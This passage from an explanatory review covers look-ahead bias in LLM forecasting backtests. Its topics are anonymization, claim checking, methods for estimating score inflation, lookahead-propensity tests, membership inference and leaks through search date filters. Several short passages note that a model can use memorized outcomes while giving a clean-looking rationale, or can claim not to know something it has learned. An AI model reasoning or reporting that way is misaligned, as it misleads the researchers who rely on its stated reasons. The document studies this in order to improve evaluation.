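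Hiding company names can even improve predictions. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports this for GPT-3.5 reading news headlines from its training period. The paper's explanation is that what the model knew about a company distracted it from the headline, and that this distraction hurt predictions more than leaked knowledge helped them.

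With newer models, hiding names seems to remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the chance of a credit-rating downgrade in the next year. The calls and outcomes came after the model's cutoff, so it had no outcomes to remember, but it still predicted better from the original transcripts than from anonymized ones. GPT-4o and o3-mini gave similar results. Ten thousand layoffs, for example, may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but an anonymized sentence about them doesn't show which kind of company it is.

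This makes the method's backtest results hard to interpret. If hiding names lowers the score, the researcher may have removed leakage, useful evidence or both. Wu and colleagues recommend checking against documents from after the cutoff, but a researcher who has enough of these documents has less need to hide names.

Removing names also doesn't reliably hide the company. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind altered news in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. A detail such as a drug approval or the number of stores can be enough to identify it. A model that identifies the company may then be able to recall its share price, but identification alone doesn't show that it did.

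Market data is easier to disguise than news stories because an alias and a series of prices contain far fewer clues. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a stock-trading test that replaces company codes with aliases and dates with day numbers. Ten attackers trying to identify the company and date got both right at most 1.5% of the time. Recovering both is harder than naming the company alone, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

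Most forecasting questions are closer to the news story. A question about whether COMPANY_1's rocket will lift off before DATE_1 gives a forecaster almost no useful information. Adding that a frozen valve stopped the first attempt would help, but it might also let a model recognize Starship.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Zhang and colleagues, whose measurements of leaked claims came up earlier, also built a system called TimeSPEC to remove such claims before the final forecast. It works in five steps:

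1. The model searches for pages from before the as-of date and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker, also built on language models, goes through the reasons claim by claim. It rejects any claim that states the outcome or its consequences, accepts definitions and stable facts, and checks the dates of the rest, using search where they are doubtful.
3. If any claim fails, the model runs different searches and writes a new draft.
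4. The checker examines the new draft.
5. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the accepted claims alone.

One test question was whether, as of 1 September 2018, Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about taking Tesla private. Qwen3.5-35B, told to respect the date, produced seven claims. Three described events in August, such as the tweet. Three were about Musk's settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model dated the settlement to late August, but it happened on 29 September. The last claim mentioned the $20 million fine, which answered the question.

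To measure how much such claims matter, Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They have the model forecast from different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value is the change in the forecast's score when that claim is added, averaged over every order in which the claims could be added.

Suppose an explanation makes only two claims, that regulators have opened an investigation (known in time) and that Musk has settled (leaked). The first alone improves the score by 0.1 and the second alone by 0.3. Together they also improve it by 0.3, because the investigation adds nothing once the settlement is known. Each claim's value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. The investigation contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.05. The settlement contributes 0.3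 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. The leaked share is therefore 0.25 out of 0.30, or 83%. In the real example it was 46%. The number of subsets of claims doubles with every added claim, so for longer explanations the researchers use a sample of up to 1,200 subsets.

They compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on the same 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs. Here their accuracy figures are converted to Brier scores:

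| Method | Qwen3.5-35B, leaked share | Qwen3.5-35B, Brier score | Kimi-K2.5, leaked share | Kimi-K2.5, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 5.2% | 0.195 | 2.7% | 0.132 |
| Instruction and claim checking | 1.6% | 0.201 | 1.7% | 0.132 |
| Instruction and search | 13.1% | 0.146 | 8.9% | 0.122 |
| TimeSPEC (all three) | 1.8% | 0.161 | 1.0% | 0.126 |

TimeSPEC removes most of the leaked claims, including those that search brings in, and keeps much of the benefit of searching. It needs several more model calls and searches per question.

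It is much less clear whether claim checking removes the leakage from the forecast. Zhang and colleagues say that unchecked knowledge can't influence the final answer, because the last step includes only accepted claims. But the model taking that step still has the outcome in its weights and is only instructed not to use it. The same kind of instruction failed in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the explanations were clean but the forecasts still showed leakage. Kimi's score didn't change when claim checking removed over a third of its leaked share. Perhaps those claims had little effect, or perhaps the knowledge behind them still affected the forecast. Brier scores on questions from after the cutoffs would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhang and colleagues report only leaked shares for those questions.

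In one of the paper's examples, the task was to rank five healthcare stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, when nobody could have expected a pandemic. TimeSPEC's leaked share was zero, yet it ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing the stock's recovery in 2019. An analyst might have made that choice without hindsight, but a model could also make it because its training data covered the pandemic, and then give an acceptable reason.

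TimeSPEC can also make a forecast worse than that of someone who didn't know the outcome. Forecasting as of 23 June 2019, a week before the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a contract worth $41 million a year, it predicted $29.5 million. Zhang and colleagues call the error honest. But they also list a maximum salary of about $39.9 million for a player with Durant's experience as legitimate evidence in another method's answer. An analyst who knew that rule could have made a much more accurate prediction.

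### Adjusting the output word by word

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to suppress the knowledge itself while the model is running. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score, then turning the scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy train two small models, one on material the large model should forget and one on material it should keep. For each word, they adjust the large model's score:

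adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

The method multiplies the large model's probability for each word by (keep probability ÷ forget probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger α suppresses more. Suppose the large model is naming a company that Pfizer might buy, and gives 80% to Medivation, which Pfizer did buy, and 20% to another firm. The forget model gives them 60% and 40%, and the keep model gives them 10% and 90%. Medivation's probability then falls to 23% with α at 1 and to 2% with α at 2.

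Merchant and Levy tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, using two 4-billion-parameter versions as the small models. From 294 large mergers they selected 41 that the large model recalled and the small one mostly didn't. They asked the large model, as of the end of the year before each deal, which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. With the adjustment, the model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from 77.9 to 77.6, or to 75.1 with a variant that bans the most suspicious words outright. Running the two small models adds about 30% to the computation for each word.

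That takes little compute, but the method needs the large model's scores for every possible word, which in practice mostly limits it to models with public weights. It is also sensitive to format. If the small models assign a high probability to a bullet point where the large one is about to write a company's name, the adjustment can turn into noise. Merchant and Levy did not test the method on forecasting questions. They trained the forget model on the particular deals it was supposed to suppress, whereas a general backtest would need material covering all relevant events after the as-of date.

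Researchers running a forecasting test would also have to decide how much knowledge to suppress. Some mergers are predictable, and a good forecaster would have named the real target in advance, so making the model name it less often is not always an improvement. If the model would have given 40% without knowing the outcome and the adjustment pushes its forecast down to 2%, the backtest will understate its skill. On a standard forgetting benchmark, Merchant and Levy could choose the α that best matched a model retrained without the unwanted text. A researcher backtesting a large model has no retrained copy, and models trained only on older text, such as the *DatedGPT* (2026) series with 1.3 billion parameters each, are far too small to substitute for one.

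## Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

Researchers can't reliably make a model ignore what it knows about later events, so some try to estimate how much that knowledge improved its score and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues attributed leakage to individual claims, so their method covers only what a model writes down. Zhang and Stadie try to measure the whole effect on the score, including the effect of knowledge that the model never writes down.

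### Why scores before and after the cutoff are not enough

The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie object that a score mixes skill, recency and leakage, and that both recency and leakage depend on the cutoff. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about events a year later, so it would score worse on later questions even if it had memorized no answers.

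To see how much this matters, they ran the check on questions where it should have found nothing. They started with 1,646 yes/no questions from ForecastBench's prediction-platform archive, all resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, then split these into an earlier and a later half. They scored each forecast by how much its Brier score improved on the crowd's for the same question.

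Four of the five models failed: GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, although none of them should have seen any of the outcomes. For comparison, the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd was 0.03. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which could be due to chance.

MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from those months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap had depended on how long a period the questions covered.

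Zhang and Stadie also treat this result as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, which is less convincing. If GPT-5 had learned some outcomes from the months after its stated cutoff of September 2024, starting the window in March 2026 would remove those questions too, and its gap would still shrink. The original gaps may therefore include some real leakage. But it would be surprising if late training data explained all four gaps, since the models come from three developers.

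### What the scores leave open

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of forecasts and outcomes alone can separate leakage from the rest. For each question, let P be the model's forecast, Y the outcome (1 or 0), X a measure of difficulty such as the crowd forecast, and G the resolution date minus the training cutoff. G is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The average Brier score for questions of a given difficulty and date is

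m(x, g) = E[(P − Y)² | X = x, G = g].

A backtest with enough questions gives a good estimate of m. The researcher wants to know m₀(x, g), the score that the same model would get using only legitimate information. The difference between the two is the leakage, L = m₀ − m, and the inflation B is its average over the questions from before the cutoff:

B = E[L(X, G) | G < 0].

The theorem assumes that leakage doesn't make scores worse before the cutoff (L ≥ 0) and that there is no leakage after it (L = 0). It assumes nothing about recency, so m₀ can change with the date in any way. The same forecasts and outcomes are then compatible with every value of B between 0 and E[1 − m | G < 0].

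To prove this, let t be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose that the honest score was m₀ = m + t(1 − m) before the cutoff and m₀ = m after it. The pre-cutoff value is a possible Brier score because it lies between m and 1. These honest scores satisfy the assumption and fit the observed scores exactly. Inflation is zero at t = 0 and rises to its maximum at t = 1, taking every value in between. Adding questions makes the estimate of m more precise but does not narrow this range.

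Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Leakage could have improved that score by anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of that range is implausible, because without leakage the model would have to be completely certain and wrong every time. A researcher could reasonably assume that it would do at least as well as someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. That narrows the range to between 0 and 0.10, which still includes the possibility that the model has no forecasting skill.

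The theorem also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff aren't evidence of a clean backtest. The earlier questions may have been harder for the model, and leakage may have made up the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already argued that memory and skill are indistinguishable before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie add recency to that argument and identify outside information about m₀ as what is missing.

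For questions that resolve after the cutoff, Zhang and Stadie count any evidence from between the as-of date and the cutoff as recency, so their estimates of inflation don't include its effect.

### How partial recall improves a score

A model may remember an outcome only partly, or have seen only hints of it. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a forecast that moves some share w of the way from the honest forecast H to the outcome:

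P = (1 − w)H + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so leakage shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest forecast would have scored b₀ = (H − Y)², the leaked one scores (1 − w)²b₀. The inflation on that question is the difference:

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

The table applies this to the earlier example of an event that happened and an honest forecast of 0.4, so b₀ is 0.36.

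| Share used (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.360 | 100% |

Small amounts of leakage inflate a squared score so much because squaring penalizes large errors most, so the first step toward the truth removes the largest part of the penalty. This applies only to squared scores. On a coding test, where a solution either passes or fails, the expected gain is w(1 − p₀), where w is the fraction of the leaked signal the model uses and p₀ is its chance of solving the problem without leakage. Using half of the leaked signal then gives only half the maximum gain.

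Inflation also depends on b₀. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, b₀ would be 0.01, and even perfect recall could improve the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and widely reported. A contamination rate, such as "the model was exposed to 20% of the answers", doesn't show how much the score improved, because the model might have predicted those answers anyway.

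The formula assumes that the leaked information favors the correct outcome. It also describes one question at a time, and nobody can observe H or w for a released model. Researchers need a baseline to compare the score with to estimate inflation in practice.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity, a method from economics, estimates leakage by comparing a model's scores just before and just after its training cutoff. Without leakage, the score shouldn't change suddenly at the cutoff, because the model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at that date. If the average Brier score is 0.14 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 for those that resolved just after, the jump of 0.05 is an estimate of the leakage near the cutoff. If the score instead worsened steadily from 0.14 to 0.19 over a year, there would be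 no jump, and the method would not attribute the change to leakage.

The method needs an accurate cutoff date and enough questions close to it. Even then, the jump can be misleadingly small. The training data may cover the last days before the cutoff less thoroughly than the year before, because some articles about those days may not have been collected yet. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are also effectively settled before it, such as who will win an election when one candidate has a decisive lead in the polls, so the model does well on those too.

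The jump also measures leakage only at the cutoff. To correct a score for the whole period before the cutoff, researchers have to extend the trend in later scores backwards, which can fail badly. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on a coding benchmark, the estimated correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on which curve they fitted and to which period.

### Comparing with a clean model

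The other estimator, difference-in-differences, uses a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. The researcher measures how much each model's score changes from before the tested model's cutoff to after it. The control's change shows the effect of timing and difficulty, and any extra change in the tested model counts as inflation. Here is an invented example:

| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Change |
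|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The estimated inflation is 0.04, so the tested model's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.18. The control can be better or worse overall than the tested model, because the method uses only the changes in their scores between the two periods. The researcher also has to weight the questions so that both periods have the same mix.

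It is hard to find a control whose performance, without leakage, would change by the same amount as the tested model's. A clean control usually has an earlier cutoff, so it was already further from the events, and its knowledge may go out of date at a different rate. A weak model may barely benefit from recency. If the control's score in the example had stayed at 0.17, the estimate would have been 0.06, and ordinary recency would have accounted for some of that. If the control lost more from the passage of time than the tested model did, the estimate would be too low.

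Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the two models' scores change in parallel on questions that are clean for both. Even if they do, this doesn't prove that they would have done so before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend publishing an adjusted score only when one of the two methods can estimate inflation for the whole period. Where possible, they prefer a live test, which has no inflation to estimate.

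They also tried a method that needs neither a cutoff nor a control. They asked the model the same question in several wordings, averaged the forecasts, and checked whether its remaining errors were correlated with its forecasts, as they would be if it partly recalled the outcomes. This method can at best detect leakage, and it misses complete recall, which leaves no errors to analyze. On real questions, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they don't rely on it.

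### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie tested the two estimators against a known amount of leakage by creating the leakage themselves. They trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens of filler text, mixed with invented news-style documents about forecasting questions. One model's documents stated how each question had turned out, while the other model got the same documents without the outcomes. For each of 988 questions, the researchers randomly included 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of these documents.

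The copy with the answers did no better than the copy without them on questions with no documents (a difference of −0.003). Its advantage was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The copy without answers also improved on the original model, by 0.036 on the topics covered, which is more than half the largest gain from the answers. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly include this improvement in the effect of leakage.

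A related experiment suggests that the pattern isn't limited to this kind of short additional training. The Hubble models were trained from scratch on data with exam questions and answers inserted. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis of the published results, inserting one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

The partial-recall formula fitted the forecasting results only roughly. The researchers estimated w from how far the model's forecasts moved (0.42 at 64 documents) and used it to predict the inflation for questions sorted into five groups by the clean copy's error. Of the ten predictions for 16 and 64 documents, seven fell within the margin of error. The worst prediction was for the group with the largest errors, where the model used much less of the leaked information than the formula assumed.

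Measured this way, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. But a question can land in the hardest group partly because the clean copy happened to do badly on it, which makes the other copy look better by comparison. Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, which avoids this problem. At 64 documents, inflation was 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the most certain third to the least certain, while the formula predicted 0.127 for the least certain third. The experiment clearly shows that planted answers inflate scores, but gives much weaker support to the idea that a researcher can tell in advance which questions will be most inflated.

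Within 90 days on either side of the artificial cutoff, the copy with the answers showed a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. As expected, there was no sign of a jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier.

But the true average inflation was 0.024, less than half the estimate. Most of the planted answers (83%) were No, so the model had also learned to lean toward No. This barely hurt its score before the cutoff, when only 17% to 18% of outcomes were Yes. After the cutoff, 35.5% were Yes, and the tendency worsened its score by 0.028. A jump can therefore come from memorized answers that help before the cutoff, side effects of training that hurt after it, or both, which is why Zhang and Stadie call it a "footprint" of contamination.

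### Results that found no leakage

Zhang and Stadie then tested released models, where nobody outside the developer knows the true answer. In one set of tests, they looked for a jump at the cutoff of each of four models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. In another, they compared five models with GPT-5 on 265 questions that resolved before July 2025 and 1,207 that resolved later.

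The detection limit in this table is the smallest effect that each test would find 80% of the time.

| Model | Estimated inflation | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jump at own cutoff** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
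| **Comparison with GPT-5** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly positive. Before the comparison with GPT-5, all five models in the second group had looked better on the earlier questions, and MiniMax-M3's advantage of 0.039 was significant, so the control made a difference to the conclusion.

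These results are weak evidence that the models are free of leakage. The average inflation that the researchers deliberately introduced in their own experiment, 0.024, is below every detection limit in the table. The comparison with GPT-5 could also miss leakage in Qwen, whose developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. Qwen could have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and equal leakage in the two periods would cancel out.

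GPT-5 may not be a good control for Qwen either. On questions that were clean for both, Qwen's advantage over GPT-5 fell by 0.015 a month. The average dates of the two groups of questions were 9.5 months apart, so if that trend had held throughout, it would have shifted the estimate by 0.14, seven times the estimate of 0.020. Zhang and Stadie use the trend only to judge the direction of the error, and in this case the error would exaggerate leakage. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate for Qwen rose to 0.055, as they had expected from a poor control.

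The jump test did find leakage in older models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems with known contest dates. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell, relative to the controls, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs. No other date tested showed a significant jump. The Claude result became marginal after the researchers accounted for problem difficulty. None of four newer models showed a clear positive jump at its cutoff, and GPT-5 showed a significant negative one. Zhang and Stadie attribute the negative jump to controls that improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems.

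### The GPT-5.5 result

ForecastBench's archive offers a better baseline than another model's backtest. It contains forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes existed, so leakage can't have affected them. Zhang and Stadie compared those forecasts with GPT-5.5's retrospective forecasts on the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate uses 60 questions from the 90 days before the cutoff and 339 from the 90 days after.

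| Variation | Jump | 95% interval | Questions before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 90 days each side | 0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 | 60 / 339 |
| 60 days each side | 0.087 | 0.067 to 0.218 | 47 / 284 |
| 120 days each side | 0.061 | 0.024 to 0.093 | 65 / 434 |
| Only live forecasts made 10–75 days ahead | 0.108 | 0.057 to 0.192 | 31 / 300 |
| False cutoff, 1 March 2026 | 0.007 | −0.020 to 0.041 | 339 / 400 |
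| False cutoff, 1 April 2026 | 0.030 | 0.004 to 0.065 | 285 / 404 |

This is fairly good evidence of leakage. The jump is positive for every window, and a gradual decline in GPT-5.5's advantage can't explain it. After the cutoff, that advantage fell by only 0.0015 a month, and correcting for the trend reduces the jump to 0.074. When the researchers moved the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later, the jump shrank by about as much as it should if the real break was in December. Moving it 60 days earlier gave a jump of −0.017 instead of the expected 0.042, but only 18 questions were left before that date.

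The results at false cutoffs are a reason for caution. Zhang and Stadie found a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, where there should be none. Across all their checks, jumps at dates without a cutoff were as large as 0.048. They point out that the whole interval for their main estimate lies above 0.048. With 120 days on each side of the cutoff, however, the interval starts at 0.024, so the result is less clearly separate from the jumps at false cutoffs.

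The earlier test of GPT-5.5 found a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not significant. That doesn't contradict the new result, because the earlier test's controls had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorized many of the same outcomes. If they had, subtracting their inflated scores would have hidden some of GPT-5.5's leakage. GPT-5.4, tested against live forecasts in the same way, had a jump of 0.037, but the interval ran from −0.015 to 0.158.

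Subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's backtest results would not reliably correct them for leakage. The estimate covers only questions near the cutoff, and in the experiment with planted answers, the jump was more than twice the true inflation.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for leakage one question at a time. They give a model a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Its lookahead propensity for that company and date is the probability it assigns to "up" plus the probability it assigns to "down". A value near 1 means that the model almost always picks "up" or "down", even though the prompt contains no news.

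The study used Llama-3.3-70B, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up". Its lookahead propensity was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days tested from 2012 to 2023, but below 0.0001 for all 7,806 company-days tested in 2024, after the cutoff.

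To test whether this memory affects the model's forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model label 91,357 news headlines as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. They then estimated how the next day's return depended on the label, the lookahead propensity, and the product of the two. The product had a positive coefficient, as expected if the labels predict returns better where the model remembers more. A good label, compared with a neutral one, was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where the propensity was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1. They found a similar but weaker pattern when the model read transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending.

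Memory may not be the only explanation. The model's recall was strongest for 2020, when prices were very volatile, and "good" news can move a price further in a volatile market. The same three labels would then predict larger returns on well-recalled days even without leakage. A simpler test, in which the model leaned toward "up" or "down" without seeing a headline, gives better evidence of recall, because that leaning predicted actual returns only where the model's lookahead propensity was high.

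Gao and colleagues also report that the product was no longer significant in 2024 and treat this as confirmation. But the propensity was almost zero for every company-day that year, so there was no variation from which to estimate its effect. The labels themselves predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as before the cutoff (0.44 points per step versus 0.21). Someone who compared only the two periods would have concluded that there was no leakage.

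In their mathematical model, leakage multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)², where L is how much the forecaster remembers about an outcome and γ is how much of that memory it uses in its forecasts. This is the partial-recall formula with w = γL. The test shows only whether γ is above zero, so it can't produce an adjusted score. It could still help a researcher choose which questions to drop, if the forecaster accurately reports what it remembers. GPT-4o, which at first said it had no record of the Biden–Xi meeting, might answer "unknown" about an outcome it had learned.

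Some evidence also suggests that leakage matters little in this kind of task. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained models only on text from before each test date. Trading on these models' reading of the news earned about the same risk-adjusted return as using a much larger model trained without the cutoff. Models may have less to memorize about a single day's return than about an election.

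### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to test whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text word by word, on the theory that a model predicts text better if it trained on it. A popular refinement, Min-K%, uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, because a few very unlikely words suggest that the model didn't train on the text.

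Many of the tests in which these methods seemed to work well were flawed, because they compared old texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, and the two differ in vocabulary. In *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in each document, without using a language model. On a standard test built from Wikipedia pages, it scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, higher than the published attacks. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also concludes that methods such as Min-K% had been telling time periods apart.

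With fairer comparisons, it is difficult to tell whether a single text was in a model's training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because a model is usually trained on each text only once, among an enormous number of others, and because texts inside and outside the training data often overlap. Stronger methods train extra models for comparison, but *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that even these methods have limited success. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, got better results by testing many documents together. This approach might help to establish whether a month's worth of news was in the training data, and so when a model's real cutoff is.

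Testing whether a model trained on a particular article would not reveal how much leakage had improved its forecasting score. The outcome of an election appears in thousands of articles, so a model that hadn't trained on one could still have learned the result from another. If the test showed that the model had trained on the article, the effect on its score would still be unknown.

Roy and colleagues tried to use membership inference to filter contaminated stock predictions. They ran five methods on seven small models with different cutoffs, giving each model 42,800 prompts about companies on particular dates. For any one date, the raw scores seemed to identify which models had that date in their training data, with the best methods reaching 0.99. But the newer models, which also had later cutoffs, assign higher probabilities to almost any text. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for each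 model's usual level, the five methods averaged between 0.487 and 0.537, about the same as guessing.

They also built a combined score that separated the two groups perfectly, but one of its inputs was the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff, which was also used to define the groups. The first version of their paper, in March 2026, reported that filtering out contaminated predictions raised returns relative to risk by 49%. They later withdrew that claim after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the other strategies but not to their own. In the corrected results, leaving out the worst-performing model worked slightly better than any filter.

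## Search results that reveal later events

A model whose training ended before the as-of date can still learn an outcome through its search tool. Most backtests try to prevent this with the search engine's date filter, but later information can still get through. Google applies the filter to the date it has on record for a page, and the forecaster then reads the current version of that page, including any later edits. A search limited with "before:2023-04-18" can therefore return a page that was later updated to mention Starship's launch on 20 April 2023.

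Paleka and colleagues collected examples of this failure. They searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result had a listed date of 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens and found four ways that later information gets through:

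| Problem | Question and as-of date | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Updated page | Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? (11 November 2021) | A database of missile launches, first published in 2017 and kept up to date through 2023 |
| Sidebar | The same question | A 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023 |
| Wrong timestamp | Will another state join NATO before 2024? (18 November 2021) | A page with a listed last update in 2020, and text about Finland joining in 2023 |
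| Telling omission | Will there be a US–Iran war by 2024? (7 October 2021) | A CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it |

Some systems also check the date printed on each page, but this would not have caught the NATO page. The timeline is even harder to catch because no single sentence in it gives the answer, though a filter could reject it for covering 2025. A filter could not reject an undated list of NATO members this way, but the list would still show which countries had not joined.

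Financial data pages are a common kind of updated page. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent with unrestricted search for the closing level of Japan's Nikkei 225 index on 23 January 2026. The top result was a Yahoo Finance table of past prices. The search engine's preview included the row for that day, so the agent copied the answer without opening the page. A date filter would let such a page through, because its address and listed date stay the same as new rows are added.

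### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and they collected about 100 pages from Google and a similar number from DuckDuckGo, using the question's opening date as the cutoff. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. The model gpt-oss-120b read each page alongside the question and its answer, and rated any information from after the cutoff on a scale from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer).

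At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The figures were 71% and 81% when counting pages that gave strong evidence but didn't settle the question. About a third of all pages contained some later information, though this could be something harmless, such as a recent copyright year.

Pages contained later information more often when the as-of date was older. On Google, about 46% did when the date fell in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it fell in 2025. Older pages have had more time to change. Later information is a particular problem for testing forecasts several years ahead, which requires an early as-of date.

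The 41% also depends on how many pages a forecaster reads. In a subset of 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer, an average of 2.6 pages out of roughly 100 did so. Ten pages picked at random would include at least one of these about 23% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since search engines are designed to put pages that answer the question near the top.

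The rating model's mistakes also add up over 100 pages. If it wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions with no leak would still have at least one page rated 4. Human checkers agreed with the model on 76% of the 134 pages they rated, but that sample is too small to rule out such an error rate. The model may also have missed leaks, because it read only selected passages of long pages. The 41% is therefore approximate, but even if the true rate were half that, a date filter alone would be inadequate.

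### The effect on Brier scores

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast those 93 questions, giving it different selections of the pages from Google. The questions had all opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages provided | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages (rated 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
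| Strongly leaking pages (rated 3 or 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Pages that reveal the answer (rated 4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

A median of 0.014 means that, with leaking pages, the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 88%. The mean is much higher because a minority of forecasts were badly wrong, perhaps because the model misread a page or the page didn't really reveal the answer. Chai and colleagues' agents scored only 48 to 69 out of 100 on resolved questions, even though they could search the web for the answers without restriction. Some pages had disappeared, some searches missed the right page, and some agents misread or distrusted what they found. A mediocre backtest score is therefore no evidence that the search was free of leaks.

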